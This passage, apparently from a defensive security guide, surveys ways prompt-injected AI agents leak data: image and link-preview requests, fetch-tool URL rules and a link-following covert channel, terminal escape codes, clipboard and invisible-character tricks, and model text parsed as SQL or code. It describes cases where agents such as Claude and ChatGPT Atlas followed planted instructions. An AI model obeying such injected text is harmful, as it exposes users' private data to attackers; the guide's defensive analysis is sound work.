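The common defences work at different points between the model's text and the outside server. Each depends on a condition that has failed in at least one product.

| Defence | How it works | What it depends on | Where that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking outside images | The renderer refuses to load images from other sites | Every product and every renderer applies the rule | Gemini Enterprise |
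| Sanitising | Software removes dangerous markup or makes it harmless | It recognises every notation and acts before display | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, Cursor |
| Content-security policy | The browser loads images only from listed sites | No listed site stores or forwards data for an outsider | EchoLeak, SearchLeak, Superhuman |
| Image proxy | A company server fetches images in place of the browser | The proxy refuses addresses that the model made up | The Teams service in EchoLeak |

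Blocking outside images is the simplest defense, and probably the best one for an assistant that doesn't need them, but it closes only one entry in the inventory. Google (2025) states that its Gemini assistant doesn't display images from outside addresses and that EchoLeak therefore doesn't apply to it. The security company Tenable also found that Gemini filtered or restricted images and links. Its researchers then looked for a leak through Gemini's tools and found one in the browsing tool.

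Google's rule also didn't cover all of its products. SC Media reported that researchers at Noma Labs found a leak through image addresses in Gemini Enterprise, the version for companies. An attacker could plant instructions in an email, calendar invitation or shared document, and an employee's routine search would trigger them. So a vendor's statement about one product is weak evidence about another, even when they share a name.

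A sanitiser lets a product keep its images, but it is easier to get wrong than removing them. EchoLeak succeeded partly because the filter looked only for particular ways of writing a link. Malformed Markdown is also a problem, because two programs can interpret it differently. Sanitising the HTML should help, because by then the renderer has turned every way of writing an image into the same kind of element. Allowing a few elements and discarding the rest is also safer than listing the dangerous ones. Neither measure would have stopped SearchLeak, because the sanitiser acted too late.

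The browser enforces a content-security policy however the image got into the page, but choosing which sites the policy should allow is difficult. Willison describes a leak in the email app Superhuman, whose policy permitted images from Google's site for documents. The same site hosts Google Forms, which stores what people submit, so an attacker could collect data there without a relay. A site run by a trusted company can therefore still be unsafe to allow if it lets strangers store data on it.

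trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* recommends permitting only specific resources that the company controls, such as its own storage area on a shared service. Even that has a gap. If a permitted site redirects the browser, the browser checks the new site against the policy but ignores the rest of the address. A rule meant to allow one folder on a shared site may then allow another. The policy also applies only to pages in a browser, which means that a phone app with its own renderer needs a separate restriction.

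An image proxy hides the reader's network address from the outside server, but it doesn't by itself protect data in the image's address, because it must send that address to the server to get the image. The Teams service in EchoLeak was effectively a proxy that would fetch from almost anywhere. Reddy and Gujral recommend a *signed* proxy, which fetches an image only if the company's software has approved its exact address with a digital signature that soon expires. How much this helps depends on how the software decides what to sign, and the signature adds nothing if the software signs every address in a model's reply.

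Reddy and Gujral compare these defences in a table. They expect a strict content-security policy or a signed proxy to stop a leak like EchoLeak, and they expect labelling untrusted text in the model's input or monitoring outgoing traffic to fail when used alone. This is plausible, because a rule about destinations holds however an attacker words the instructions. But it is only their judgement, as they ran no experiments, and a policy is strict only if somebody has found every relay on its list of allowed destinations.

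In ChatGPT, OpenAI judges the exact address instead of the site. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on a list of trusted sites because many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and because strict lists produce so many warnings that people learn to click through them. ChatGPT loads an address automatically only if a separate program, which records public web pages and has no access to users' conversations, has already found it. An address that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything private from it. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for a different source or shows the user a warning.

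This prevents the model from writing a secret into a new address, the method used in both Copilot leaks. The model can still leak some information through its choice of which public addresses to load. Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI acknowledges this, and suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address repeatedly in one session. It also warns that some of OpenAI's own developers may not know about the protection and may leave it out of new products, as happened with the Mac and iPhone apps.

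### When a vendor declines to fix a leak

Vendors don't always agree with researchers that a leak is a vulnerability. In October 2025 Checkmarx, another security company, reported to Microsoft that Copilot Chat would load an image whose address contained a secret key from a developer's computer. Checkmarx argued that the attack was serious because the agent only had to read a web page the attacker controlled, and the user didn't have to click anything. It conceded that getting the agent to read the page could be complicated.

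Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix. It replied that the attack needed several user actions outside the default setup and didn't work reliably in different environments, and that the product displayed warnings. It also assumed that users review and trust the code they choose to run, which suggests that the case concerned a code editor rather than the office assistant affected by EchoLeak. Microsoft passed the report to its engineers to consider making the behaviour clearer to users.

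Under Microsoft's published standard, a prompt injection is a vulnerability when it has a security impact, such as data exfiltration. Checkmarx did show data leaving, so the disagreement is mainly about how easily an attacker could cause this and how much responsibility falls on the user. Microsoft's first reason is hard to assess because the published reply doesn't identify the extra actions. The argument about trusted code seems weaker, because a developer can read code before running it but can't check an image that loads as soon as the reply appears.

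Google blocks outside images in Gemini, but the two companies' policies are more alike than this suggests. Checkmarx also told Google that Gemini still displayed clickable links that could carry data. Google closed the report after four days, marking a fix as infeasible and the risk as too minor to track as a security bug. It removes links it already knows to be malicious, but this doesn't help against a site an attacker has just set up. In November 2025 Willison noted that Google listed data leaks in Antigravity, its AI code editor, as "known issues" for which it would not pay researchers a reward.

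Both companies leave some leaks for users to manage. When a vendor decides a leak is not a vulnerability, it may never appear in the public catalogue of flaws. Engineers who fill in their inventory from the catalogue alone could miss an image or a link that still sends data out.

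## Links that software opens without a click

A link in a chat window normally sends nothing until somebody clicks it, but messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram open links automatically to show a *link preview*, a small box with the page's title, a short description and often a thumbnail. (Programmers call this "unfurling" a link.) Requesting the page sends the whole address to the outside server, including anything private that a model put in it, as an image request does. An agent can therefore leak private data just by posting a message that contains a link.

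The furniture shop's inventory lists a preview of this kind, which nobody at the shop was responsible for. Real products have the same problem, partly because it's often unclear which machine sends the request.

### Who sends the request

Mysk's *Link Previews* (2020) describes tests of popular chat apps by two researchers working in their spare time. The results are too old to rely on for any particular app, but they show the possibilities:

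- *The sender's device.* In iMessage, WhatsApp, Viber and Signal, the sender's app fetched the page and attached the finished preview to the message. The recipient's device didn't contact the site at all.
- *The recipient's device.* Two apps, which Mysk did not name, fetched the page as soon as the recipient saw the message. This also gave the site the recipient's network address, and so an approximate location. One maker had fixed this by the time Mysk published, and the other was working on it.
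- *The app maker's server.* Slack, Discord, Zoom, LinkedIn, Facebook Messenger and several others sent the address to a server, which fetched the page and returned a preview to both sides.

Mysk considered it acceptable for the sender's device to fetch the page, on the assumption that whoever sends a link trusts it. That is reasonable for people, who have usually seen the page they are sharing, but not for a model, which may have just written the address on a stranger's instructions.

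When the app maker's server fetches the page, the request doesn't pass through the network of the company running the agent. The agent's firewall permits the connection to Slack, and Slack's server then contacts the outsider. EchoLeak similarly used a Microsoft service as a relay, but a preview server is designed to fetch pages from outside addresses. An inventory entry should name both the app and the machine that sends the request, because the machine determines whose controls apply.

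Slack's preview servers downloaded up to 50 MB from a link. Instagram's had no size limit, and after Mysk sent one link to a 2.6 GB file, Facebook's servers downloaded about 24.7 GB in total. Instagram's and LinkedIn's servers also ran code from the linked page.

### Why the pathway may have no owner

An agent's developer can fairly say that the agent only wrote text, and the app's maker can say that previews work as they always have. When Mysk reported the unlimited downloads, Facebook replied that they were intended, and Twitter gave a similar answer about its own previews. Those replies came before chatbots with access to private data were common in messaging apps.

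Rehberger described the risk for AI agents in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Embrace The Red, 2024). A Slack bot that reads web pages could take in a prompt injection and post a link containing part of the conversation. Slack would then send that data to the link's server when it fetched the preview. Willison (2024) noted in August that this could happen in any chat that includes a vulnerable bot with access to private data. Slack lets developers switch off previews for each message, and Rehberger's remedy was for the bot's code to do so whenever it posts.

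Slack has two settings for link previews, one for ordinary pages and one for images, video and audio. *Unfurling links in messages* explains that a developer has to turn off both to stop all previews, and advises developers to consider doing this for messages from a language model. Slack's security guide goes further and recommends disabling previews by default for any address that a model may have written, in both new and edited messages. It also suggests limiting the addresses an app may use to an allowlist of sites.

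This makes the agent's developer responsible. That is defensible, since the developer knows which messages came from a model and Slack may not. But previews are on by default, so a developer who never reads the guide leaves the pathway open. Slack's documentation is also inconsistent about who sends the request. The page on previews says "our servers must fetch every URL in a message", while the security guide describes the developer's app contacting the attacker's site. An engineer who had read only the guide might look for the request in the wrong logs.

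Slack's servers fetch every address to find out what kind of content it leads to before deciding whether to show a preview. A message without a preview may therefore still have caused a request. As with images, engineers should test for this by checking the log of a server they control instead of looking at the chat.

Anthropic published a Slack connector that shows how easily a team could overlook this. It let models post to Slack through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* reports that the connector left link previews on. A user who restricted it to a single private channel might reasonably let it post without approval, since the only apparent effect would be messages that colleagues could read. In the advisory's demonstration, however, a document containing a prompt injection caused Claude to post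 a link in such a channel, and Slack's request for the preview sent a message from another channel to an outside server.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the connector two days later, possibly because of the report. It did not plan to fix security flaws in archived connectors, but people were still downloading this one more than 14,000 times a week. Fixing the flaw takes two lines of code, the same two settings that Slack documents, but each organisation that uses the connector has to add them itself. Rehberger understood that Anthropic would not list the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so organisations that search the catalogue would probably not find it.

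### PromptArmor's test

In February 2026 the security company PromptArmor invited the public to test combinations of agents and messaging apps. The company's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes the test website, which logs requests for previews of its pages. If an agent posts a link to the site and the app fetches a preview, the log includes the request and any data in the address.

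The program that fetched the page, such as Slack's or Telegram's, can be identified from the log, but the agent that wrote the link is harder to determine. PromptArmor therefore lets users "claim" a log entry and report which agent they were using. Users can also report combinations of agent and program that produced no request. The site uses these reports to show which combinations are riskiest and which appear safe.

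PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, was exposed by default to data leaks through link previews when people used it in Telegram. One line in OpenClaw's settings turns the previews off, which stops the data from reaching the test site. Apostol reported in *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* that Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio agents, and Slack with certain bots, were also susceptible. According to *The agentic browser attack surface you are not thinking about*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog, Teams with Copilot Studio accounted for the largest share of the preview requests. SoftwareSeni attributes this to how many businesses use the combination.

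A logged request is strong evidence that a combination of agent and messaging app can leak data, because it records the effect itself. The number of requests is much less informative, because the testers were volunteers and a widely used combination would produce many entries even if it were no more dangerous than an obscure one. Reports of safe combinations are weaker still, since the tester may have changed a setting. A company that runs an agent in a messaging app should treat the published results as a reason to test its own setup, and repeat the test when the agent or the app changes.

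PromptArmor assigns responsibility to both messaging apps and agent developers, although Apostol writes that it places most of it on the apps. It says the apps should let developers control previews, and developers should use that control or pass the choice on to users. PromptArmor would also like apps to support preview settings for individual channels, so that previews could be turned off in channels that contain an agent. This seems the most useful of its suggestions, because a company could then close the pathway even if the agent's developer had forgotten about it.

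### Previews that go to the model

When a user's message contains a web address, some assistants' harnesses request the page and add a preview, consisting of its title and description, to the model's input. This text can contain a prompt injection that the user never sees.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, tested this with Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model that had a tool for making web requests. The user asked only for a summary of a page. In 423 of 480 runs, the model followed instructions planted in the page and contacted the researchers' collecting server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final reply looked harmless. In 120 runs with ordinary pages, the model never contacted that server.

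Lan and colleagues then compared defences, with 30 runs for each. All 30 attacks succeeded without a defence. A stricter system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) reduced the success rate to 67%, and adding labels that marked the page as untrusted lowered it to 57%. The labels alone had no effect. An allowlist of sites stopped every attack, because software checked each request after the model made it.

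The experiment favoured the attacker. The secret was already in the model's input, the original system prompt was minimal, and the attacker's server was plainly not on the allowlist. It is also hard to explain why the model apparently stopped attempting the attack when a filter checked addresses for random-looking text, since the filter examined requests only after the model had written them. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current products. The advantage of restricting destinations over warning the model about untrusted text is more likely to hold elsewhere, as Reddy and Gujral also expected.

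### OpenAI's rule for addresses

An agent with a browsing tool can open pages without a link preview. Opening a page this way is a declared action, but the address can still carry data out, so OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict which addresses their agents can open.

ChatGPT's protection, which OpenAI described in January 2026, works in this order:

1. A crawler, a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the addresses of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
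2. When the agent is about to open an address, software looks for exactly that address in the crawler's record.
3. If the address is there, the agent opens it automatically.
4. If not, the software tells the agent to try another website or shows the user a warning. The warning displays the address and explains that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

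For example, the address of a furniture maker's public catalogue would pass the check, but the same address with a customer's name added to the end would fail, even though it leads to the same site. Embrace The Red adds that, as far as Rehberger understands, ChatGPT also treats any address the user types into a message as safe for that conversation.

OpenAI says this check guarantees only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through an address. A malicious page can still pass, because the check doesn't establish that a page is trustworthy or free of injected instructions. Data can also still leak through the model's choice of which recorded pages to open, but to exploit this, an attacker would need suitable pages in the record beforehand. Rehberger thinks that storing each response for even a few minutes would make the attack harder, since a repeated visit would no longer reach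 the server.

### Claude's fetch tool

In September 2025, Anthropic released a web-fetching tool for developers that did not let Claude make up the addresses it opened (Willison, 2025, *Claude API*). Willison later summarised the rule as allowing only addresses that the user had entered or that Anthropic's search tool had returned. Even if an injection persuaded Claude to add private data to an address and try to open it, the software would block the request.

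The actual rule was looser than this. Before July 2026, Anthropic's developer documentation listed the results of earlier fetches among the permitted sources, so Claude could open the links on a page it had already opened. Anthropic did warn of "residual risk" in the documentation and advised developers not to use the tool where Claude handled both sensitive data and untrusted input.

Ayush Paul published an attack on this part of the rule on 9 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, reports that Paul used a website he had made to persuade Claude to follow a series of links. The links Claude chose revealed the user's name, home city and employer to Paul's server. These details came from Claude's memory of earlier conversations. A model can therefore leak information by choosing which links to open, even when it writes none of the addresses.

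Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from opening links found in fetched pages. It did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem internally. The flaw was probably a design decision rather than a programming mistake, since the documentation listed fetched pages as a source of links. Following links is a normal part of browsing, and a rule against made-up addresses appears to cover the danger.

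Paul's attack is an example of a *covert channel*, a route that carries information although nobody designed it to. dyb's *The Read-Only Lie* traces the idea to a 1973 paper by the computer scientist Butler Lampson. A model's choice among N addresses conveys at most log₂ N bits (three bits for eight addresses), and k such choices convey at most k log₂ N bits. dyb estimates that the personal details in Paul's demonstration came to about 143 bits, roughly the size of 18 characters in an ordinary text file, so even a very low-capacity channel can leak something valuable.

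The limit also shows why restricting the number of requests helps. Anthropic's tool has a setting for this, but according to its documentation there was no default maximum. Developers could also restrict the tool to particular sites, although Anthropic cautioned that a different site's name can appear to match if it uses lookalike letters from other alphabets.

### How the two rules compare

Both rules stop the simplest leak, in which a model writes private data into a new address and opens it unnoticed. The rules differ in how they treat links on other people's pages.

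| | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can open automatically | Recorded public addresses and those the user typed | Addresses from the user or from search |
| A new address that the model writes | The agent tries another site, or the user sees a warning | The tool refuses |
| A link on a page the agent has opened | It opens if the crawler has recorded it | The tool refuses unless the user or search also supplied it |
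| What the model can still reveal | Its choice among recorded pages | Its choice among the addresses supplied |
| Main cost to users | Warnings about pages the crawler hasn't recorded | The agent can't browse from page to page |

Anthropic's rule seems the better choice for an assistant that handles confidential files and also reads strangers' pages, because a malicious page can no longer supply the links Claude chooses from. Under OpenAI's rule, an outsider could prepare pages and wait for the crawler to record them.

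It is more inconvenient in ordinary use, however. An agent that can't follow links has trouble with a manual spread over many pages or a long list of search results on a shop's website. The user has to paste in each address, or the search tool has to find it. As a compromise, dyb suggests letting the agent follow links only on sites the user has named in the current conversation. This would require one extra confirmation, and Paul's attack could still work if the user named the malicious site.

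OpenAI's rule allows more browsing, but when the crawler has no record of a page, the user gets a warning and has to judge an unfamiliar address. This is difficult if the private information in the address looks like a meaningless code. New pages and private sharing links are likely to trigger the warning even when they are harmless.

An inventory entry for either tool should state exactly where permitted addresses can come from. An entry that said only "Claude can't make up addresses" would have been accurate before July 2026, but it wouldn't have led engineers to look for Paul's leak. The documentation from before the fix also listed the developer's own tools as a source of permitted addresses, which Willison's summary leaves out. Willison wrote about Claude's chat product, so a developer who uses the tool in another application should check that the fix applies there too.

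Link previews need a separate entry in the inventory, even if the agent's own fetch tool limits which addresses it opens. If an agent posts an address in Slack, Slack's server can request it without checking OpenAI's crawler or Anthropic's list of permitted sources.

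## Terminals, clipboards and pasted text

Programmers often read a model's replies in a *terminal*, a window in which they type commands and programs print text. Like a chat window, a terminal is a renderer. It normally loads no images and shows no link previews, but it does act on some of the text that programs print.

### Escape codes

An *escape code* is a sequence of characters that a terminal carries out as an instruction instead of displaying. Programs use these codes to colour text, move the cursor, clear the screen and copy text to the clipboard, as jvns.ca's *Standards for ANSI escape codes* (2025) explains. A code can also hide text by giving it the same colour as the background.

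In some terminals, an escape code can cause a network request. MITRE's *CWE-150*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, mentions a terminal that could look up an outsider's domain name when it received a code for setting the working directory. The domain name can carry data, as an image address can. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* reports that Apple's Terminal still had this problem in December 2024, so a reply could leak anything in the model's input without the user clicking a link.

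Printing a reply or a log is therefore a pathway in itself. The furniture shop's log viewer shows transcripts as plain text, but an engineer might open the same logs in a terminal, so the terminal needs its own entry in the inventory. The entry should name the terminal program, because there is no agreed list of codes that every terminal supports.

The problem is much older than language models. MITRE traces it to at least 1994 and lists several older flaws in which programs failed to filter escape codes from log files.

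### Tests with language models

Leon Derczynski reported in November 2024 that many language models can write escape codes. Soon afterwards, Rehberger wrote a small command-line program to test what could happen if a prompt injection triggered these codes. The program sent a document to OpenAI's GPT-4o and printed the model's summary. When the document contained injected instructions, the summary could make the terminal beep, change colour, move the cursor and clear the screen.

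Rehberger also got replies to write to the user's clipboard. Most of the terminals tested removed the final line break, but some kept it, which would make a pasted command run immediately. A reply could also contain a clickable link with private data in its address. The terminal in Microsoft's VS Code editor asked for confirmation before opening the link, and Apple's Terminal didn't support such links.

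These tests are better evidence about terminals than about AI products, because Rehberger built the program for the tests and some demonstrations took several tries. The security company Trail of Bits tested a real product, Anthropic's command-line programming assistant Claude Code. Its *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that version 0.2.76 didn't filter escape codes from the descriptions and output of connected tools. In one demonstration, a tool returned several sentences, one of which was invisible on the screen. Claude read the hidden sentence and advised the user to download software from the server named in it.

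In that case the codes came from a tool instead of the model, and they hid part of the model's input from the person supervising it. An inventory should still include this pathway, because many others rely on that person to notice problems. The version tested is long out of date, so the result is only weak evidence about Claude Code today.

Developers can test whether a particular model writes escape codes. The security scanner garak has a set of tests for this, based on Derczynski's finding. In 2026 AVID, a database of AI flaws, published garak results in which Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 produced raw escape codes in 6 of 58 attempts and Essential AI's rnj-1-instruct in 12 of 58. The scanner deliberately tries to draw the codes out, so these figures don't show how often they would appear in normal use, but they show that a developer can't rely on either model never to write one.

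### Removing the codes

On 30 April 2026 MITRE added advice about language models to CWE-150. MITRE advises developers to strip escape codes from a model's output, or neutralise them (for example, by turning them into visible characters), before sending the output to a terminal or any other renderer that would act on them. One way to do this is to allow only printable characters and expected whitespace, such as line breaks.

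MITRE rates the effectiveness of filtering escape codes out of a model's output as "High". That seems right, because a filter works regardless of why the model wrote the code. MITRE also suggests removing escape codes from the model's vocabulary, but rates this as "Limited" because the model might still assemble a code from smaller pieces. A model that can run programs could also get a program to print one, so the filter needs to act just before the text is displayed.

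The filter protects only the programs that apply it. An assistant might clean the replies it prints but save the originals in a log, which somebody later opens in a terminal. In July 2025 Trail of Bits released a security wrapper for connected tools that can remove these codes, but *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) lists this feature as optional, so a team that uses the wrapper still has to check the setting.

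Showing the codes in an approval prompt is safer than deleting them. In one case that MITRE lists, an application removed the codes from a filename when it asked the user for permission, but kept them in the filename it used. The user saw the wrong name and could have granted access to the wrong file. Rashidi (2026) argues in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that an approval view should show exactly what the model receives.

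OpenClaw, the agent that PromptArmor found leaking data through link previews, also had a flaw in its approval prompts before version 2026.3.25. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35651* (2026), a malicious tool could put escape codes in its title to change what the user saw when deciding whether to approve it. The codes could also reach the permission log and mislead anyone who checked the decision later.

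### What the clipboard holds

With copy and paste, a person moves the model's text to where it can have an effect. A customer who presses the copy button in the furniture shop's chat window chooses where to paste the text, but may not know exactly what it contains. The button runs code that can put different text on the clipboard from what the page displays.

In October 2025 OpenAI launched Atlas, a browser with an agent that can operate websites. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon demonstrated a website whose buttons put a phishing link on the clipboard. If the agent clicked a button, the user might later paste the link into the address bar and reach a fake login page. Android Authority's *OpenAI's Atlas browser has a security flaw* (2025) quotes Pliny explaining that the copied text was not visible to the agent because the website's code supplied it.

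The click was a declared action, and the change to the clipboard was its side effect. A transcript of the agent's work might show the click but not the copied text. The copied text could also take effect much later, in a different program.

*Cybersecurity experts warn OpenAI’s ChatGPT Atlas is vulnerable to attacks* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI, when asked for comment, referred to a statement by its security chief, Dane Stuckey. The statement described several safeguards, including a "Watch Mode" for sensitive sites, but called prompt injection an unsolved problem. The article also quotes Willison's complaint that the main defence seemed to be expecting users to watch the agent carefully. Watching wouldn't help much in this case, because users normally can't see the clipboard's contents.

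Another Atlas flaw involved its address bar, which accepts both web addresses and instructions to the agent. Researchers at the security company NeuralTrust found that when text was disguised as an address, Atlas could treat it as an instruction from the user. The Hacker News (2025) describes a hypothetical attack in which a "Copy link" button supplies the text. Futurism's *Barred Out* notes that the attack works only if the user copies and pastes the text. Atlas treats the text as trusted because the user pasted it, so an inventory entry should record whether pasted text gains the user's authority.

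Little public information exists on how assistants and browser agents use the clipboard. Pliny's demonstration was a social media post, and neither Nolan nor Android Authority mentions a fix. With so few published tests, the absence of a known clipboard flaw is weak evidence that a product is safe.

### Invisible characters

A copy button can work correctly and still copy something the user didn't see, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, includes many characters with no visible shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file (a simple table format). Of these, 130 had no visible effect. According to the paper, this may depend on the context, so a character that is invisible in a chat window could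 be visible in another program.

Invisible characters in pasted text can carry instructions into a model. Embrace The Red's *ASCII Smuggler Tool* describes a demonstration by Riley Goodside in which such instructions caused ChatGPT to create an image. Models can also write invisible characters, and Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* warns that these may leak data when a user copies and pastes a reply. An employee could check every visible word of a model's paragraph before posting it on a public website and still disclose private information hidden in it.

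Rehberger recommends removing invisible characters, but some emojis and some languages written from right to left depend on them, so deleting them all would damage some ordinary text. Flagging messages that contain an unusually large number is a reasonable compromise, though it could miss a short secret. To test a copy button, engineers should compare the characters on the clipboard with those on the screen, since the pasted text may look identical.

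### Commands that users paste

Pasting text into a *shell*, the program that runs commands typed into a terminal, can do more damage than pasting it into a document. In a technique called ClickFix, criminals already persuade people to do this by giving them fake instructions for fixing a computer problem. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* cites the security company ESET's finding that these attacks rose by more than 500% in the first half of 2025.

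*AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* describes a case that the security company Huntress investigated in December 2025. A Mac user searched for how to clear disk space and found a shared ChatGPT conversation near the top of the results. An attacker had created the conversation, which presented a command as a safe way to clean up the computer. The user pasted the command into Terminal, and it installed malware that stole the user's password and took full control of the machine. Huntress found similar conversations on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

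Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* describes another shared ChatGPT conversation, made to look like an installation guide for Atlas. In both cases, the person who pasted the command had not taken part in the conversation. If a product lets users publish conversations, the inventory needs to list the public page as a separate surface and include strangers among its consumers.

A harmful command could also reach someone through their own assistant. In a test by the security company CloudSEK, AI-written summaries repeated text that a web page had hidden from human readers, which told them to run a harmless command. iTnews' *AI summarisers open to 'ClickFix' social engineering attacks* reports that the method sometimes failed because the summariser mixed the instructions with the visible text. The researchers recommend removing hidden text from a page before a model reads it.

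In March 2026 Apple added a warning to macOS that appears when someone pastes a possibly harmful command into Terminal. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* lists a "chat agent" among the places the command might have come from. The user can choose "Paste Anyway", but MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reports that this option does not appear when macOS recognises known malware.

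The general warning is for people who don't regularly use Terminal. That probably keeps it from becoming a nuisance, but it leaves out many programmers, who are among the people most likely to paste commands from an assistant. Companies also give genuine instructions that look much like the scams. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) criticises Apple itself for telling administrators to copy and paste a "near-unintelligible command".

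### Recording a step that needs a person

Official advice often treats human involvement as a safeguard. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, for example, classes drafting text for human review as a safer use of a model, and recommends human approval for high-risk actions such as running scripts. This is sensible if the reviewer can tell what the text will do. The Mac user in Huntress's case read the instructions before pasting the command, but couldn't see what the program it downloaded would do.

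An inventory entry should record the person's act separately from any protection it provides. The field for whether a person must act should name the person and the act, and state what the person can see before acting. The act belongs in the "existing guard" field only if the person can understand what is about to happen and has a real chance to refuse. Willison notes a new term, "meat proxy", for someone who blindly copies and pastes AI output to colleagues. If staff routinely do this, their involvement delays the effect but isn't much of a check.

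In the furniture shop, a human agent who issues a refund can compare the amount with the customer's order, so the agent's decision counts as a guard. A customer who presses the copy button can't see invisible characters in the text, so the entry for that risk should say "customer copies and pastes" in the field for the person's act, and "none" under existing guard unless the shop's software removes the characters.

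Severity scores don't make this distinction. OSV's *GHSA-4hmj-39m8-jwc7* (2026) gives the flaw in OpenClaw's approval prompts 4.3 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the standard scale. The same formula would give 5.3 if no person had to act. A lower score makes sense when a person might notice the problem and refuse, but this flaw could change the information the person relies on to decide. Engineers who rank pathways by these scores should check whether the reduction is justified.

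## Programs that parse model text as code, queries or commands

The Mac user in Huntress's case had to paste the attacker's command before it could run. Many applications skip this step and pass a model's text directly to a database, a shell or a programming language interpreter. These programs parse the text by fixed rules and execute the result.

### How ordinary text becomes an instruction

Suppose a customer named O'Brien contacts the furniture shop, and the assistant looks up the name in the ticket database. Databases commonly take instructions in SQL, a language that uses single quotation marks to mark the start and end of text. If the shop's software pastes the name into an SQL query unchanged, the database treats the apostrophe as the end of the name and parses "Brien" as part of the instruction, so the query fails. Other text pasted in the same way can produce a working instruction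 that nobody at the shop wrote, which is called *SQL injection*.

The rules of the database's parser determine which characters are data and which are instructions, whatever the developer asked the model to write. Other parsers have different rules:

- A program that imports CSV files splits each line at the commas. A product listed as "sofa, grey" may fill two columns and push the price into the wrong one.
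- A template engine fills placeholders in a standard email with a customer's details. If it treats the model's text as part of the template, it also fills in anything there that looks like a placeholder.
- An evaluator runs text as program code. If it accepts a full programming language, it can do whatever the account running it can do.
- A harness's tool-call parser that searches the whole reply could carry out an example request from a reply that was only explaining the request format to a programmer.

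In many products the model writes the whole database query. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes how the model interprets the user's request and writes an SQL statement, which connecting software passes to the database. A website visitor with no direct access to the database can therefore change it by asking in plain language. In the paper's example, the chatbot's account could read every table and run any kind of statement. An inventory entry for a database query should list the account's permissions, because they limit the damage a bad query can do.

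Researchers have paid less attention to the harness's parser. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) argues that most work on agent safety examines the model, third-party add-ons or the agent's overall behaviour, and assumes that the code between the model and its tools is correct. But that code can have flaws. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) cites one in the tool-call parser of vLLM, a program for running language models. The furniture shop was therefore right to list its tool-call parser separately from the tools.

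### OWASP's "Improper Output Handling"

The usual name for this kind of flaw is improper output handling, from OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks in applications that use language models. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* defines it as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it reaches other components. Because a prompt can influence the output, OWASP compares the flaw to giving users indirect access to extra functions.

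In a browser, the consequences include cross-site scripting and forged requests in a logged-in user's name. On a company's servers, an outsider might choose which addresses a server contacts, gain permissions they shouldn't have, or run their own code. OWASP's examples include a reply passed straight to a shell, a file path built from model text, and a marketing email that includes unescaped model text.

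OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user and checking its output before a backend function uses it. It also recommends encoding output for the place where it will appear, using parameterised queries for databases, setting a strict content-security policy for web pages, and monitoring output for unusual patterns.

*Excessive agency*, a separate entry on the list, covers applications that give a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the example of an email summariser that can also send email. Even if every parser in such a product worked correctly, the model would still have a power it doesn't need. *Overreliance* concerns people who depend too much on the accuracy of a model's output, such as a human agent at the furniture shop who believes a false statement about the refund policy. An earlier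 edition of the OWASP list had a separate entry for overreliance, and the 2025 edition has one for misinformation.

OWASP's categories of improper output handling and excessive agency overlap in practice. In one of its scenarios for improper output handling, a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table in a database, and the application runs it. The database parses the query correctly because it is valid SQL. The simplest fix is to use an account that can't delete tables, which is a remedy for excessive agency. Engineers therefore shouldn't spend long deciding which category an entry belongs to. The entry needs to record both how the consumer reads the text and what the consumer has permission to do.

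OWASP moved improper output handling from fifth place to tenth in its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent, and reports that the entry now also covers terminals and renderers that fetch outside files automatically. Three-quarters of the ranking comes from a vote among practitioners, and the rest from data on 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases. The ranking covers all applications, so it is a poor guide to the danger in a particular one, especially one that runs model text as code.

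A search of those databases for similar flaws should cover more than one category. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches OWASP's entry to two standard weakness types, improper encoding and unsafe loading of stored data. But Ma and colleagues found that injection and code-execution types accounted for 65.9% of the flaws that an attacker could exploit only through a language model.

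### The LangChain calculator

LangChain, an open-source library for building applications with language models, once included a calculator that took questions in ordinary language. A model turned each question into Python code, and a Python interpreter ran the code to get the answer.

NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains that this design relied on the prompt to restrict the model to mathematics. A user could ask for other code, and the interpreter would run that too. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10.

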